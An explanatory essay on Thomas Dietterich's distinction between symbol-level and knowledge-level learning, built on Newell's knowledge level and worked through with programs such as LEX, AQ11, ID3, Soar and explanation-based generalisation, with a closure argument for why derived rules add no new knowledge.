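# Symbol-Level and Knowledge-Level Learning in Self-Improving Systems

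## What is a program's knowledge, as opposed to its code?

Symbol-level learning and knowledge-level learning are two ways a computer program can improve. In symbol-level learning, the program gets faster at using the knowledge it already has, while in knowledge-level learning it gains new knowledge and can reach answers that no amount of computing would have given it before. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew this distinction in *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986), at a time when researchers called both simply "learning". The distinction applies to any system that improves itself.

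Asking that requires a way to describe what a program knows without just listing its code. Dietterich took his from Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon University, who gave the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in August 1980. *AI Magazine* printed the address in 1981, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* reprinted it in 1982. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) set out to say what knowledge is. He complained that his colleagues used the word loosely, for whatever a representation has, although they had an almost technical meaning for "representation" (the data structures in a program, together with the procedures that read and write them).

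### A level above the program

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels. The circuit level has voltages and currents, the logic level has bits, and the program level has symbols and expressions. Each level has its own parts and laws, so a programmer can work for years without knowing much about circuits. Engineers can still build each level out of the one below. Newell calls the program level the symbol level. A symbol-level description covers a system's data structures and the processes that operate on them.

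He proposed one more level on top, the knowledge level, which describes the system only as an agent with goals, actions it can take and a body of knowledge. It leaves out how the agent stores what it knows, how much it can store and in what order it works things out. A single law, the principle of rationality, connects the parts: if an agent knows that one of its available actions leads to one of its goals, it selects that action.

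Newell then defines knowledge as whatever an observer has to attribute to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. He thought knowledge had to be defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, though this can seem backwards. For example, a good chess player can answer many questions about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can next move, and what changes if the bishop moves first. Such questions have no obvious end, so nobody could list in advance all the facts the player knows about the position. The player's head, or the machine, holds a finite structure and a process that produces these facts when they are needed.

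Newell summarized the point as "representation equals knowledge plus access." Access is a computation, so it takes time and memory, while knowledge itself takes neither. The same knowledge may take little computation to access in one representation and a great deal in another. Most of what follows in this subject depends on this difference between knowledge and access.

Newell also claimed that people in the field already talked this way. When they said that a chess program could not avoid a tie because it did not know about repeated positions, they meant that no amount of processing by the program as it stood would produce the right move. He classified research the same way. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, mattered because it captured what medical experts know, though it processed that knowledge with adapted versions of familiar methods. Berliner's backgammon program mattered for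 its processing instead. It improved radically when Berliner smoothed the jumps between the many local formulas it used to score positions, which added nothing to anyone's knowledge of backgammon.

An observer who infers an agent's knowledge from its behaviour can be wrong. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich imagines an agent named Garfield who walks to a refrigerator, opens it and eats everything inside. An observer would naturally conclude that Garfield is hungry and knows that refrigerators hold food. But his behaviour would be just as rational if he believed that the refrigerator was about to explode and that only eating its contents could prevent this. Both explanations satisfy the principle of rationality, so the observer chooses between them using his own sense of what is plausible.

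### The monkey, the bananas and the missing premise

Dietterich's 1986 paper applies the method to an old puzzle. A monkey is in a room with a chair and a bunch of bananas hanging from the ceiling, out of reach. Suppose the monkey is rational, wants to eat bananas, and knows that it can push the chair, climb on it, grasp bananas and eat them. Suppose it also knows where the bananas and the chair are, and that it could grasp the bananas from the chair. Then it knows that pushing the chair under the bananas, climbing up, grasping them and eating them will get it what it wants. By the principle of rationality, this sequence is one of those the monkey might carry out.

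The prediction is weaker than it looks because the argument does not rule out other ways to get the bananas. It also depends on every assumption about the monkey's goals and knowledge. For example, a monkey that dislikes bananas may leave them hanging, unless it wants to give them to a friend who likes them.

The argument does not depend on anything inside the monkey. The monkey may have the whole plan in memory, work it out on the spot, or run through a fixed routine with nothing that corresponds to a belief about chairs. In each case it does the rational thing, and the knowledge-level description is the same.

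The argument is missing a premise, though. The monkey is assumed to know what each action does, but the conclusion is that it knows what the whole plan does. To connect the two, Dietterich needs an axiom he calls knowledge closure: an agent that knows a body of facts F also knows everything that follows deductively from F. This set of consequences is the deductive closure of F, written Cn(F).

This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose that a statement p already follows from F, and that someone now adds p to the agent's memory as a separate item. The closure stays as it was:

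Cn(F ∪ {p}) = Cn(F), whenever p is in Cn(F).

A program can add to its memory without gaining knowledge. Two programs can also store different sentences and know the same things, provided that the same conclusions follow from both sets. Dietterich prefers to avoid sentences altogether, because the choice of vocabulary belongs to the symbol level. He suggests identifying an agent's knowledge with a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways the world could be that are consistent with what the agent knows. Any two sets of symbols that pick out the same worlds represent the same knowledge.

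The closure assumption is harmless for a monkey with one chair, but not for chess. Dietterich considers an ideal player whose goal is to win and who knows the starting position and the legal moves. The rules determine which moves, if any, force a win from each position, so under closure the player knows those moves. He plays perfectly and knows the outcome of every possible game, so he would learn nothing from a book of openings.

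No machine can play chess like that, because getting from the rules to the winning moves takes either time to search for them or memory to store them beforehand, and chess would require an infeasible amount of either. Dietterich sums up the ideal agent as the Advice Taker, the program John McCarthy proposed in 1958 to reason from statements in logic, with infinite time and memory. Describing a program at the knowledge level means treating it as if it also had infinite time and memory.

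### A radical approximation

Philosophers had often considered the idea that knowledge is closed under logical consequence, but had given it up because no real person knows all the consequences of what they know. Newell knew this, but he kept the idea and defended it as an approximation.

Like every level of description in a computer, the knowledge level is approximate. When a circuit fails, for example, the program misbehaves in a way that nothing in the program explains. Circuit failures are rare enough that programmers can mostly ignore them, but descriptions at the knowledge level fail often, which is why Newell called it a *radical* approximation.

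A knowledge-level description sometimes yields no prediction. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a condemned man must open one of two identical doors. A tiger is behind one, and a lady whom he will marry is behind the other. The princess who loves him has found out which is which, and she knows that the lady is her chief rival. She nods towards a door, he opens it, and the story ends. Even if we knew everything the princess knew and wanted, we could not predict which door she would choose, because her goals conflict and there may be no higher principle that reconciles them.

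At other times the knowledge level yields a false prediction. It is unreliable for predicting whether someone still remembers a telephone number he has just looked up, or what a student can say about a new set of axioms after studying them for a few minutes. It is much more reliable for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of numbers.

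Newell admitted that calling the knowledge level an approximation sounded like a dodge, since almost any theory could be defended that way. He answered that the cases in which it goes wrong can be explained at the symbol level below it, where researchers had spent twenty-five years building models of how programs search and retrieve what they have stored. This answer seems right, but it means that the two descriptions only work as a pair. The knowledge level by itself hides a great deal about learning. For example, at the knowledge level, a beginner who has just read the rules of chess and a world champion know the same things about which moves win.

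### Rules that replace reasoning

In the 1980s several groups were building programs that had knowledge they could not readily get at. Such a program starts from a domain theory, which *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) defines as the rules and facts the program uses to explain why an example falls under a concept. For the card game hearts, the domain theory would include the rules that players must follow suit if they can, that the highest card of the suit led takes the trick, and that the player who takes a trick gets one penalty point for each heart in it. These rules don't specify which card to play, so a player has to work that out from them.

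In explanation-based learning, a system proves from the domain theory why one example holds, then stores a generalised form of the proof as a rule. *Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) illustrates this with a student who watches a teacher play hearts. The eight of hearts has been led, and the teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two, plays the seven. The student reasons that whoever wins the trick will take penalty points, so it is better to lose it, and that high cards are dangerous later, so it is better to get rid of the highest card that is sure to lose. This explanation doesn't depend on the score or the teacher's cards in other suits, so the student drops those details and keeps a rule: in a trick with hearts in it, play the highest legal card that cannot win. Later, the student holds the ace, eight and four of spades, and the ten of spades and the queen of hearts are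 on the table. The student can use the rule to pick the eight of spades immediately, without repeating the reasoning.

Chunking does something similar inside Soar, a general problem-solving system that *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) proposes as a foundation for general intelligence. Soar treats every task as a search. In the eight puzzle, eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a three-by-three board, and each move slides a tile into the gap. When three moves are possible and no stored rule picks one, Soar has reached an impasse, and it sets up a subgoal to choose among them. After resolving the impasse, it builds a new rule from the items that were in its working memory beforehand and led to the result. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* calls this "permanent goal-based caching", where a cache is a store of results kept for reuse. With the rule in place,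 Soar does not run into the same impasse again (*Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, 2019).

A system that stores such rules might also use them to find better ones. In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements to itself help it make further improvements. A simple case is a program that speeds up its own search and then uses the faster search to look for the next speed-up.

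It matters whether such a process increases a system's speed or its knowledge, because speed alone only brings the system closer to the deductive closure of what it already knows. The improvement can still be large. The rules of chess determine which moves win, so a chess program that only got faster could in principle go from beginner's play to perfect play without learning any new facts. But a monkey that has not seen the bananas will not find out where they are by thinking faster.

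## How did Dietterich separate getting faster from knowing more?

Before 1986, most machine learning researchers defined learning as improved performance. They took the definition from Simon's *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983), which counts as learning any adaptive change that lets a system do the same task, or similar ones, more efficiently and more effectively the next time. This definition covers both a program that gets faster and a program that gains knowledge, without distinguishing between them.

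Simon called the definition only partially satisfactory, and others found counterexamples. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, pointed out that he shaves better after changing his razor blade, but nobody would say that changing the blade teaches him anything. He also told his readers that he was born on a Tuesday. They learned this fact, but it is hard to imagine a task it would help them with. Arthur Samuel's checkers program got worse at beating strong opponents after practising against weak ones, so by Simon's definition it had learned with respect to one task but not another of the same sort. Scott concluded that learning is the acquisition of knowledge from experience, whatever its effect on performance.

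Dietterich thought researchers had redescribed acquiring knowledge as improving performance because they could measure performance and had no agreed account of knowledge. In retrospect, he wrote, this was "all a maneuver to avoid talking about knowledge." Newell had since supplied an account of knowledge, which made the maneuver unnecessary.

### What the programs could answer

Dietterich compared several well-known programs' knowledge before and after learning, treating each program as if it had unlimited time and memory.

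LEX solves integration problems in calculus. It starts with a set of operators, such as integration by parts or moving a constant factor outside the integral. It searches breadth-first, trying every one-step solution, then every two-step solution, and so on. After solving a problem, it identifies which uses of an operator led to the solution and which did not, then generalises from these cases to form heuristics about when each operator is worth trying. Its successor, LEX2, deduces its heuristics instead. For example, LEX2 uses the integral of 5x to derive the rule that when a constant multiplies a function, it should move the constant outside the integral.

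Before LEX had learned any heuristics, it could already solve every problem that its operators can solve, given unlimited time, because breadth-first search eventually reaches every solution. After learning, it solves the same problems sooner. Dietterich concluded that LEX's learning is invisible at the knowledge level. This conclusion applies to LEX as a whole, and it changes if the analysis covers only LEX's store of heuristics.

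MRS is a deductive database, which stores facts and rules and answers questions by drawing conclusions from them. If a user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, MRS can confirm that Socrates is mortal. It cannot determine whether Homer is mortal, even with more computing time, because nothing in its memory mentions him. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, MRS can infer that Homer is mortal without being told. The added fact lets MRS reach an answer that it could not have reached before, although few people would have called it a learning program.

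AQ11 works out general rules from examples. Dietterich imagines giving it three: a small red square that is pretty, a big black circle that is pretty, and a small black circle that is not. AQ11 prints the rule that all big or red objects are pretty. Before it received the examples, it could not have classified any object, however long it ran. Afterwards it can classify objects that were not among the examples, such as a big red circle. But the rule does not follow from the examples, because "all big or square objects are pretty" fits them equally well.

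Dietterich tried to preserve a deductive reading of AQ11 by attributing more knowledge to it. Perhaps it already knew that either everything big or red is pretty, or everything big or black is. The small black circle that is not pretty rules out "big or black", so "big or red" follows. This works for one case, but AQ11 had also produced rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. To explain those rules the same way, an observer would have to say that AQ11 came with knowledge of soybeans and of every other subject anyone tried it on, which Dietterich called absurd.

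### The definitions of 1986

Dietterich used these observations to define two properties. A system is *deductively describable* if an observer can describe and predict its behaviour as deduction from a set of sentences that don't refer to the program's internal symbols. A system shows *knowledge-level learning* if an observer attributes knowledge K₁ to it at one time and K₂ at a later time, where K₂ > K₁.

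The sign ">" has an exact meaning here. A body of knowledge settles a sentence if it implies either that the sentence is true or that it is false. Write D(K) for the set of all sentences that K settles. Then:

K₂ > K₁ if and only if D(K₁) is a proper subset of D(K₂).

So K₂ must settle every sentence that K₁ settled, and at least one more. It may settle the old sentences differently, which allows a learner to correct its mistakes. But changing a program's conclusion from "Homer was mortal" to "Homer was not mortal" does not count as learning unless the program also settles a sentence that was open before. Forgetting does not count either, nor does gaining some knowledge while losing other knowledge, because K₂ then no longer settles everything that K₁ settled.

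Three classes follow from the two properties:

- LEX and LEX2 are deductively describable but do not learn at the knowledge level. They do symbol-level learning, an improvement in computational performance that leaves the knowledge-level description unchanged.
- MRS is deductively describable and does learn at the knowledge level. Dietterich called this deductive knowledge-level learning, and he noted that such a system amounts to a symbol-level learner with an outside source of facts.
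- AQ11 learns at the knowledge level but is not deductively describable. It does nondeductive knowledge-level learning, as does ID3, another program that builds rules from examples.

Dietterich defined the nondeductive class as "knowledge level learning that cannot be described at the knowledge level". He meant that an observer can describe AQ11's knowledge before and after it processes the examples, but cannot predict the change using only its earlier knowledge and the examples.

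### Pretty and ugly objects

The change is easiest to follow in Ross Quinlan's ID3. Dietterich works through a case in which every object is either pretty or ugly and has three features: colour (red or black), size (small or large) and shape (circle or square). ID3 is given two examples, and after each one it is asked to classify a large black circle.

| Examples so far | ID3's rule | ID3's verdict on a large black circle | What the examples imply about it |
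|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Nothing |
| A small red square is pretty | Everything is pretty | Pretty | Nothing |
| Also, a large black square is ugly | Red things are pretty, black things are ugly | Ugly | Nothing |

There are only eight kinds of object here. Suppose ID3 starts out knowing that colour, size and shape together determine whether an object is pretty. The two examples then settle two kinds and leave six open, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to classify all eight that are consistent with the examples. ID3 makes an inductive leap by choosing one of the 64. Size separates the two examples as well as colour does, so ID3 could just as well have chosen "small things are pretty".

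Unlimited computing time would not narrow down the 64, nor would it explain why ID3 first classifies the large black circle as pretty and later as ugly. In ordinary deduction, a conclusion still follows after someone adds more premises. ID3 reverses its conclusion, so no fixed set of starting premises can yield both classifications by deduction.

### Bias

An observer has to look at how ID3 stores its rules to predict what it will do. ID3 keeps them as a decision tree, a branching series of tests on an object's features, and it prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples. After one example, the smallest tree has no tests and labels everything "pretty". After two, the tree needs one test, and ID3 happens to pick colour.

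Researchers call such a preference a bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing among generalisations other than their consistency with the examples. Dietterich listed seven biases from programs of the time. Some programs chose the shortest description, others chose the most general or the most specific one, and others were limited to rules that could be written in a restricted language. Nearly all of these biases are syntactic, meaning that they concern the form of a rule, and a knowledge-level description does not include syntax.

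If someone could restate a bias as a belief about the world, though, the leap would become an ordinary deduction from that belief and the examples. Dietterich conjectured that no single set of logical axioms, given to a learning system as background knowledge, can capture any of the syntactic biases on his list. He had no proof. His evidence was that AQ11 seemed to need new beliefs for every new subject, and that at least one bias, the preference for the most specific description, makes a program withdraw earlier conclusions as new facts come in.

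He acknowledged one exception, which Benjamin Grosof had pointed out to him. If a program considers only rules in a restricted language, and that language has finitely many rules, then its bias is equivalent to a belief that one of those rules is correct. Each example removes some of the candidates.

In the pretty-objects example, suppose a program starts from the assumption that an object is pretty exactly when it has a particular combination of features, such as "red and square" or just "small". There are 27 such rules, because a rule can require either value of each feature or ignore the feature. Eight of them fit the small red square. The ugly large black square removes two of those eight, and each of the remaining six requires a pretty object to be small or red. The program can therefore deduce that a large black circle is ugly, which is also ID3's classification. It cannot classify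 a small black circle, because the six rules include both "small things are pretty" and "red things are pretty", but ID3 classifies it as ugly anyway.

Dietterich considered this a very special case because most interesting programs, including LEX, use languages that allow infinitely many rules. Grosof and Stuart Russell took the idea much further in a paper at the 1987 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. They treated learning from examples as inferring a hypothesis from bias and observations, both written in first-order logic. In *Declarative Bias*, Russell and Grosof (1990) claim that committing to a given set of candidate rules is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence.

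This is a good reply for restricted languages, but it does not defeat the conjecture. The sentence for a given set of rules is a claim about one subject, and Russell and Grosof (1990), in *A Sketch of Autonomous Learning using Declarative Bias*, describe it as reflecting knowledge of that subject. Dietterich's conjecture, however, was about a single set of beliefs that would serve a program everywhere. To handle a program that changes its bias when the evidence goes against it, Russell and Grosof also had to depart from ordinary deduction. They used ranked default assumptions, which a program can give up later, as Greiner, Silver and colleagues (1988) explain in *A Review of Machine Learning at AAAI-87*.

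Bias can also prevent learning. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a program with a fixed language may be unable to describe the concept it is supposed to learn. But a program with no bias needs far too many examples. Dietterich shows this in his later survey *Machine Learning*, using Leslie Valiant's criterion that a learner's rule must be approximately correct with high probability.

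Suppose that the correct rule is in a set H of candidates, and that the program picks any candidate that fits m randomly drawn examples. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that at least one such candidate survives is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, where |H| is the number of candidates. This chance stays below δ if

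m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln|H|).

With ten two-valued features, there are 3¹⁰ rules of the "red and square" kind, and 140 examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. If H contains every possible rule, the formula gives 7,128 examples, although only 1,024 different objects exist.

### The computational-closure test

Dietterich later rewrote the whole argument in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* to correct what he called the "imprecision and confusion" of the 1986 paper. The main change is that an observer now decides what a system knows from its computational closure, which is what the system would do if it had infinite computational resources before selecting its actions.

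The two tests can give different results. A program might store "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" but have no procedure for combining them. The deductive closure of its sentences would include "Socrates is mortal", but its computational closure would not, because the program would never act on that conclusion, however long it ran.

Nobody can run a program forever, but Dietterich argues that inspecting the code often shows whether more time would change the result. His example is Prolog, a logic-programming language that replaces MRS in the rewritten chapter. Prolog's proof method is complete, meaning it finds a proof whenever one exists, so when it fails to prove that Homer is mortal, more time would not help.

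He also replaced deductive describability with predictability. A system is predictable at the knowledge level if an observer can predict its behaviour using the principle of rationality. The observer no longer has to decide which of the program's data structures count as true sentences. "Deductive" and "nondeductive" knowledge-level learning therefore became "determined" and "non-determined".

The new names fit better because the kind of reasoning inside a program does not decide its class. LEX uses induction to find its heuristics, but as a whole it only gets faster. LEAP, a program for designing computer chips, watches design steps, proves that they are legal and generalises the proofs, all of which is deduction. But it then prefers the steps it has seen to other legal steps, on the assumption that they are good as well as legal. That assumption is an inductive leap, so Dietterich classes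 LEAP as non-determined. Cain (1990), in *A comparative survey of integrated learning systems*, still sorted by type of inference, with explanation-based learning at the symbol level and induction among the nondeductive methods. LEX and LEAP show that type of inference can give the wrong class, though it is a reasonable first guess.

The rewritten chapter also relaxed the condition for learning, so that K₂ now only has to be different from K₁, "and preferably larger". This helps with ID3, which classifies every object after one example and only changes some of those classifications after a second. Under the strict 1986 condition, the new rule on its own would not count as a gain. However, read literally, the looser wording also counts forgetting as learning.

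### Applying the test to a new system

The test comes down to a few steps:

1. Decide what belongs to the system, and list what goes in and what comes out.
2. Take the system as it was before the supposed learning. Cut off further input and work out what it would answer with unlimited time and memory.
3. Do the same for the system as it is afterwards.
4. Compare the answers. If they are all the same and the system has become more efficient, it has done symbol-level learning.
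5. If the answers differ, ask whether an observer could have predicted the new ones from what the system already knew and what it was told. If so, the learning is determined. If not, it is non-determined.

The chapter's shortcut for step 4 is that a system learns at the knowledge level if and only if it receives input that changes its behaviour. A reading from the system clock counts as input. The 1986 paper allowed for knowledge-level learning without input.

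Suppose a route planner has a complete road map. If it stores the routes it has already worked out, it responds faster, but it would have given the same routes without them if it had unlimited time. If a driver tells it that a bridge has closed, it gives new routes, and anyone with the map and the news about the bridge could predict them. If it starts avoiding the ring road on Fridays after three slow Friday trips, its routes change again, but the map and the three trips together don't imply that next Friday will be slow.

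## Why can chunking and explanation-based learning not add knowledge?

Dietterich argued that a program that learns by explanation gains no new knowledge, even though it ends up with a new rule that covers cases it has never met. He used a small problem from Mitchell and colleagues in which a program has to decide whether it is safe to stack one object on top of another.

### The stacking problem

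The program starts with a domain theory of four rules:

- It is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile, or if x is lighter than y.
- x is lighter than y if x weighs less than y.
- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
- An end table weighs 5 (a default assumption).

Someone then gives the program an example of safe stacking, in which object a is on top of object b. Object a has a volume of 3 and a density of 2, and b has a volume of 5 and a density of 4. To explain why this is safe, the program works out that a weighs 3 × 2 = 6 and b weighs 5 × 4 = 20. Object a is lighter than b, so it is safe to stack a on b. The example may also include the objects' colours and owners, but the proof does not use them, so they will not appear in the rule.

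To generalise the proof, the program starts from the conclusion and goes back through the same rules, with x and y in place of a and b:

safe to stack x on y

⇐ x is lighter than y

⇐ weight(x) < weight(y)

⇐ volume(x) × density(x) < volume(y) × density(y)

Mitchell and colleagues use the stacking problem to show that replacing a proof's constants with variables is not enough to generalise it, though several earlier researchers had assumed it was. If the 6 and the 20 became two unrelated variables, the rule would no longer connect each weight to the volume and density it came from.

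The program stores the result as a rule that it is safe to stack x on y if x's volume times its density is less than y's volume times its density. The next time someone asks about two objects, the program can do two multiplications and one comparison instead of searching for a proof. This saves little work with only four rules, but in a larger theory, finding the proof may be most of the work.

The program could already answer all of these questions. Given any two objects with known volumes and densities, it could work out both weights and compare them. It could also have proved that object a was safe to stack on object b before anyone gave it the example, so it did not learn anything about them either. With unlimited computing time, it would behave the same way before and after learning.

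The rule is narrower than the theory. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to put b on top of a, and a is not fragile. The rule does not apply, because 20 is not less than 6, but the theory still implies that this is safe. The program therefore has to keep the theory alongside the rule.

### The closure argument

The same reasoning works for any domain theory T. A question comes with some facts E, such as the volumes and densities of two objects, and the conclusions available to the program are those in Cn(T ∪ E), the deductive closure of the theory and the facts together. Let r be a rule that the program has derived from T. Then:

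Cn(T ∪ {r} ∪ E) = Cn(T ∪ E), whenever r is in Cn(T).

In ordinary logic, adding r to T cannot remove any conclusions. It cannot add any either, because wherever a proof uses r, the program could insert the proof of r from T and reach the same conclusion by a longer proof.

The program may go on to learn many more rules, and it may use earlier ones to derive later ones. Write T₀ for the original theory and let each later stage add one rule:

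Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ ∪ {rₙ₊₁}, where rₙ₊₁ is in Cn(Tₙ).

Suppose that Cn(Tₙ) = Cn(T₀), which is true when n is 0. The next rule is already in Cn(Tₙ), so adding it leaves the closure unchanged, and Cn(Tₙ₊₁) = Cn(T₀). By induction, the equality holds after any finite number of rules. It would hold even for infinitely many rules, because each proof uses only finitely many of them. Later rules may be much more useful than earlier ones, but they all follow from the original theory.

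This argument is about which sentences follow from the theory. To conclude anything about what the program does, we must also assume that its search eventually finds every proof that exists. Breadth-first search does this, but a program that follows one line of reasoning to its end before trying another may get stuck on a line that never ends. If such a program checks a stored rule first, it might reach an answer it would otherwise never reach. Its computational closure would grow although its deductive closure stayed the same. Dietterich's examples avoid this problem because he assumes the programs' search methods are complete, but many real programs have incomplete ones.

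### Chunks as derived rules

A chunk has the same form as a rule derived from a proof, although Soar doesn't construct a proof to make it. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how the new rule is built. Its conditions are the working-memory items that already existed before the subgoal and that Soar examined during it, and its actions are the subgoal's results.

In one example from the eight puzzle, Soar's goal is to get the gap into the centre of the board, and it has to evaluate moving tile 8 to the left. Soar makes the move in a subgoal, finds that the gap is now in the right place, and marks the move as a success. It then builds a chunk that immediately marks any move as a success if the move brings the gap to where it belongs and every tile is either in position or irrelevant for now. The chunk does not mention tile 8 or its location, because Soar never examined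 them while solving the subgoal.

Soar also has to replace its temporary labels for particular objects with variables. It replaces every occurrence of a label with the same variable, and different labels become variables that cannot stand for the same object. Laird and colleagues admit that this involves guessing which objects must be the same and which must be different, but the guess errs on the side of making the rule too narrow.

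Let P be Soar's existing rules, and suppose they produced the result g from the items w₁, …, wₖ. Then P already implied that g follows if w₁, …, wₖ are present. A chunk is a generalised version of this statement, so the closure argument applies to it with P in place of T. Without the chunk, Soar would have reached the same result by going through the subgoal again.

### What the example is for

If the theory already implies every rule that the program could learn, it should be possible to derive those rules without examples. Computer scientists already had a technique for this called partial evaluation. A partial evaluator takes a general program and whatever is known in advance about its input, does all the work it can ahead of time, and outputs a more specialised program. For example, given a program that raises x to the power n and the fact that n is 3, it could output a program that computes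 x × x × x.

A partial evaluator can do the same with the stacking theory. Without knowing anything about x and y, it replaces each condition with the rules that establish it, until only directly observable features are left. Treating fragility as observable, this gives five conditions, each of which would be enough to make stacking safe:

- y is not fragile.
- volume(x) × density(x) < volume(y) × density(y).
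- y is an end table, and volume(x) × density(x) < 5.
- x is an end table, and 5 < volume(y) × density(y).
- x and y are both end tables, and 5 < 5.

The last one can never hold, so the evaluator can drop it. The second is the rule the program learned from objects a and b. The third is the rule Mitchell and colleagues derive in their version of the problem, where the example is a box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on an end table. An example picks out one item from a list the theory had already determined.

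*Explanation-Based Generalisation = Partial Evaluation* (van Harmelen and Bundy, 1988) claims that the two techniques in its title are equivalent, and Prieditis connected them in the same year. The equivalence supports Dietterich's classification, since nobody would expect a partial evaluator to discover new facts about the world. Dietterich described symbol-level learning as improving a program while preserving its correctness, and he suggested that researchers borrow methods from automatic programming. Researchers can check any learned rule against the original theory, which serves as the specification.

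The example still has a practical use, because the full list of rules may be enormous. Mitchell and colleagues consider a program that is given the function of a cup and must work out what cups look like, so that a vision system can recognise them. Without examples, the program would in effect have to design every possible kind of cup, and it could spend most of its computation on cups that nobody will make. Examples direct it to the kinds that exist. They therefore carry information about the program's surroundings, but this information only affects which consequences of its theory the program works out first.

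*Lazy Partial Evaluation* presents an alternative to full partial evaluation and to learning from single examples. The method works from examples, but it also generalises and stores the work that went into failed proofs. Together, the stored proofs, including the failures, are equivalent to the original definition, so the program can safely replace the definition with them. The paper reports that this method needs much less computation than explanation-based generalisation and avoids the potentially vast memory requirements of partial evaluation.

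Rosenbloom and Aasman accept in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* that examples are logically unnecessary when a program fully believes its domain theory. But they think the equivalence with partial evaluation leaves out programs whose theories include statements they don't yet believe. In their illustration, a program is told that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It can explain this if dolphins are mammals, although it had believed they were fish. Partial evaluation could have produced the same explanation without Fred, but the program would have had little reason to believe it. Fred's example therefore affects what the program believes as well as what it works out first.

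### When the premises fail

The closure argument applies only if every stored rule follows soundly from what the program already accepts, so it does not cover Rosenbloom and Aasman's dolphin. The program must also correctly record what each result depended on, take in no outside information, and add rules without removing anything.

Default assumptions can violate the soundness requirement. In the stacking theory, an end table weighs 5 by default, but its volume and density may imply a different weight. Suppose a fragile end table has a volume of 3 and a density of 1, so it actually weighs 3 and a box that weighs 4 is too heavy for it. The rule the program learned from the box and the end table only checks that the box weighs less than 5, so it allows the stacking. If the program would otherwise have dropped the default after measuring the table, the stored rule has changed its answer.

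A program can also store a rule that goes beyond what it proved. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, found this in LEX2, the calculus program. When LEX2 solves the integral of 5x², it proves that moving the constant outside the integral leads to a solution for a whole class of similar problems. It then stores a rule that this is the *best* step for all of them. For the integral of 0x⁴, the rule recommends moving the zero outside, when it would be better to multiply by zero first and integrate 0. The proof was valid but showed only that the step works, so storing it as the best step was an inductive leap. LEX2 as a whole still solves the same problems as before, because the detour ends in a correct answer. The leap is visible only if we look at which step LEX2 recommends as best.

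If the record of dependencies is incomplete, the stored rule may be too general. Suppose the stacking program failed to record that its proof used the objects' densities, and stored the rule that x is safe to stack on y whenever x has the smaller volume. It would then put a block with volume 3 and density 11, which weighs 33, on top of object b, which weighs 20. At the knowledge level this counts as a change in what the program knows, even though the new belief is false. As Dietterich notes, the knowledge level does not refer to a system's environment, so the knowledge an observer attributes to the system can be completely inaccurate.

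Soar takes a small risk of this kind. To make chunks faster to match, it removes conditions that hardly restrict them. In the eight-puzzle chunk, this removes tests that together implied that the gap would end up in the centre, the only square with four neighbours. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a chunk slightly more likely to be too general, but report that it never caused a problem in practice. It is safer for a chunk to be too specific. If Soar explores a dead end while solving a subgoal, the chunk may include irrelevant conditions from it. Soar will then use the chunk less often than it could, but the chunk will not produce any new conclusions.

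The argument fails more directly when a system takes outside input, because a fact from outside may not be in Cn(T). If the stacking program records that object a has a volume of 3, it has gained knowledge, just as Prolog did when a user told it that Homer was a man. The system that Laird and colleagues describe keeps such input out of its chunks by not building a chunk when a subgoal's result comes from outside and does not depend on anything already in working memory.

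A program can also lose knowledge if it removes or blocks what it started with. If the stacking program kept its learned rule and deleted the theory, it could no longer work out that b is safe to stack on a when a is not fragile. A program that only learns to ignore parts of its search still contains the theory, but it can also become unable to reach some conclusions.

Rules can guide a search by changing the order in which options are tried or by removing some of them. Soar can do both, since it can mark one option as better than another or reject an option entirely. With unlimited time and a search that covers everything, changing the order only affects how soon the program finds a solution, whereas rejecting an option may prevent it from ever finding one. Some rejections are harmless. In the eight puzzle, Soar rejects a move that would undo the previous one, since this would only return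 it to a position it has already reached. *Explanation Based Learning: A Problem Solving Perspective* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1989) describes Prodigy, a system that learns rules for controlling its search from successful decisions, failures that wasted effort and unforeseen interactions between goals. A rule learned from failure is safe for pruning as long as every option it removes would have failed.

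A rule learned from success is a much worse basis for pruning, because it covers only some of the cases in which a step is useful. Mitchell and colleagues use the integral of 7x² to derive the rule that moving a constant outside an integral is useful when the constant multiplies a power of x other than x⁻¹. If a calculus program moved constants outside only when this rule applied, it would not move the 5 outside the integral of 5 sin x. It could then no longer solve that problem, even with extra computing time, unless another operator could handle it. The program might not learn a better rule either, because it learns from problems that it solves, and the restriction would block the solutions it needed.

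If a question has several acceptable answers and the program stops at the first, changing the order in which it finds them can change the answer it gives, even though the closure stays the same. The chip-design program LEAP, for example, came to prefer the design steps it had seen over other legal ones.

### Justified by what the program already knows

Mitchell and colleagues presented explanation-based generalisation as a way to overcome the main weakness of learning from examples, which is that a program cannot justify its generalisations. ID3 has no good basis for choosing "red things are pretty" over "small things are pretty", but the stacking program can prove its rule. Explanation-based generalisation therefore seems the better way to learn.

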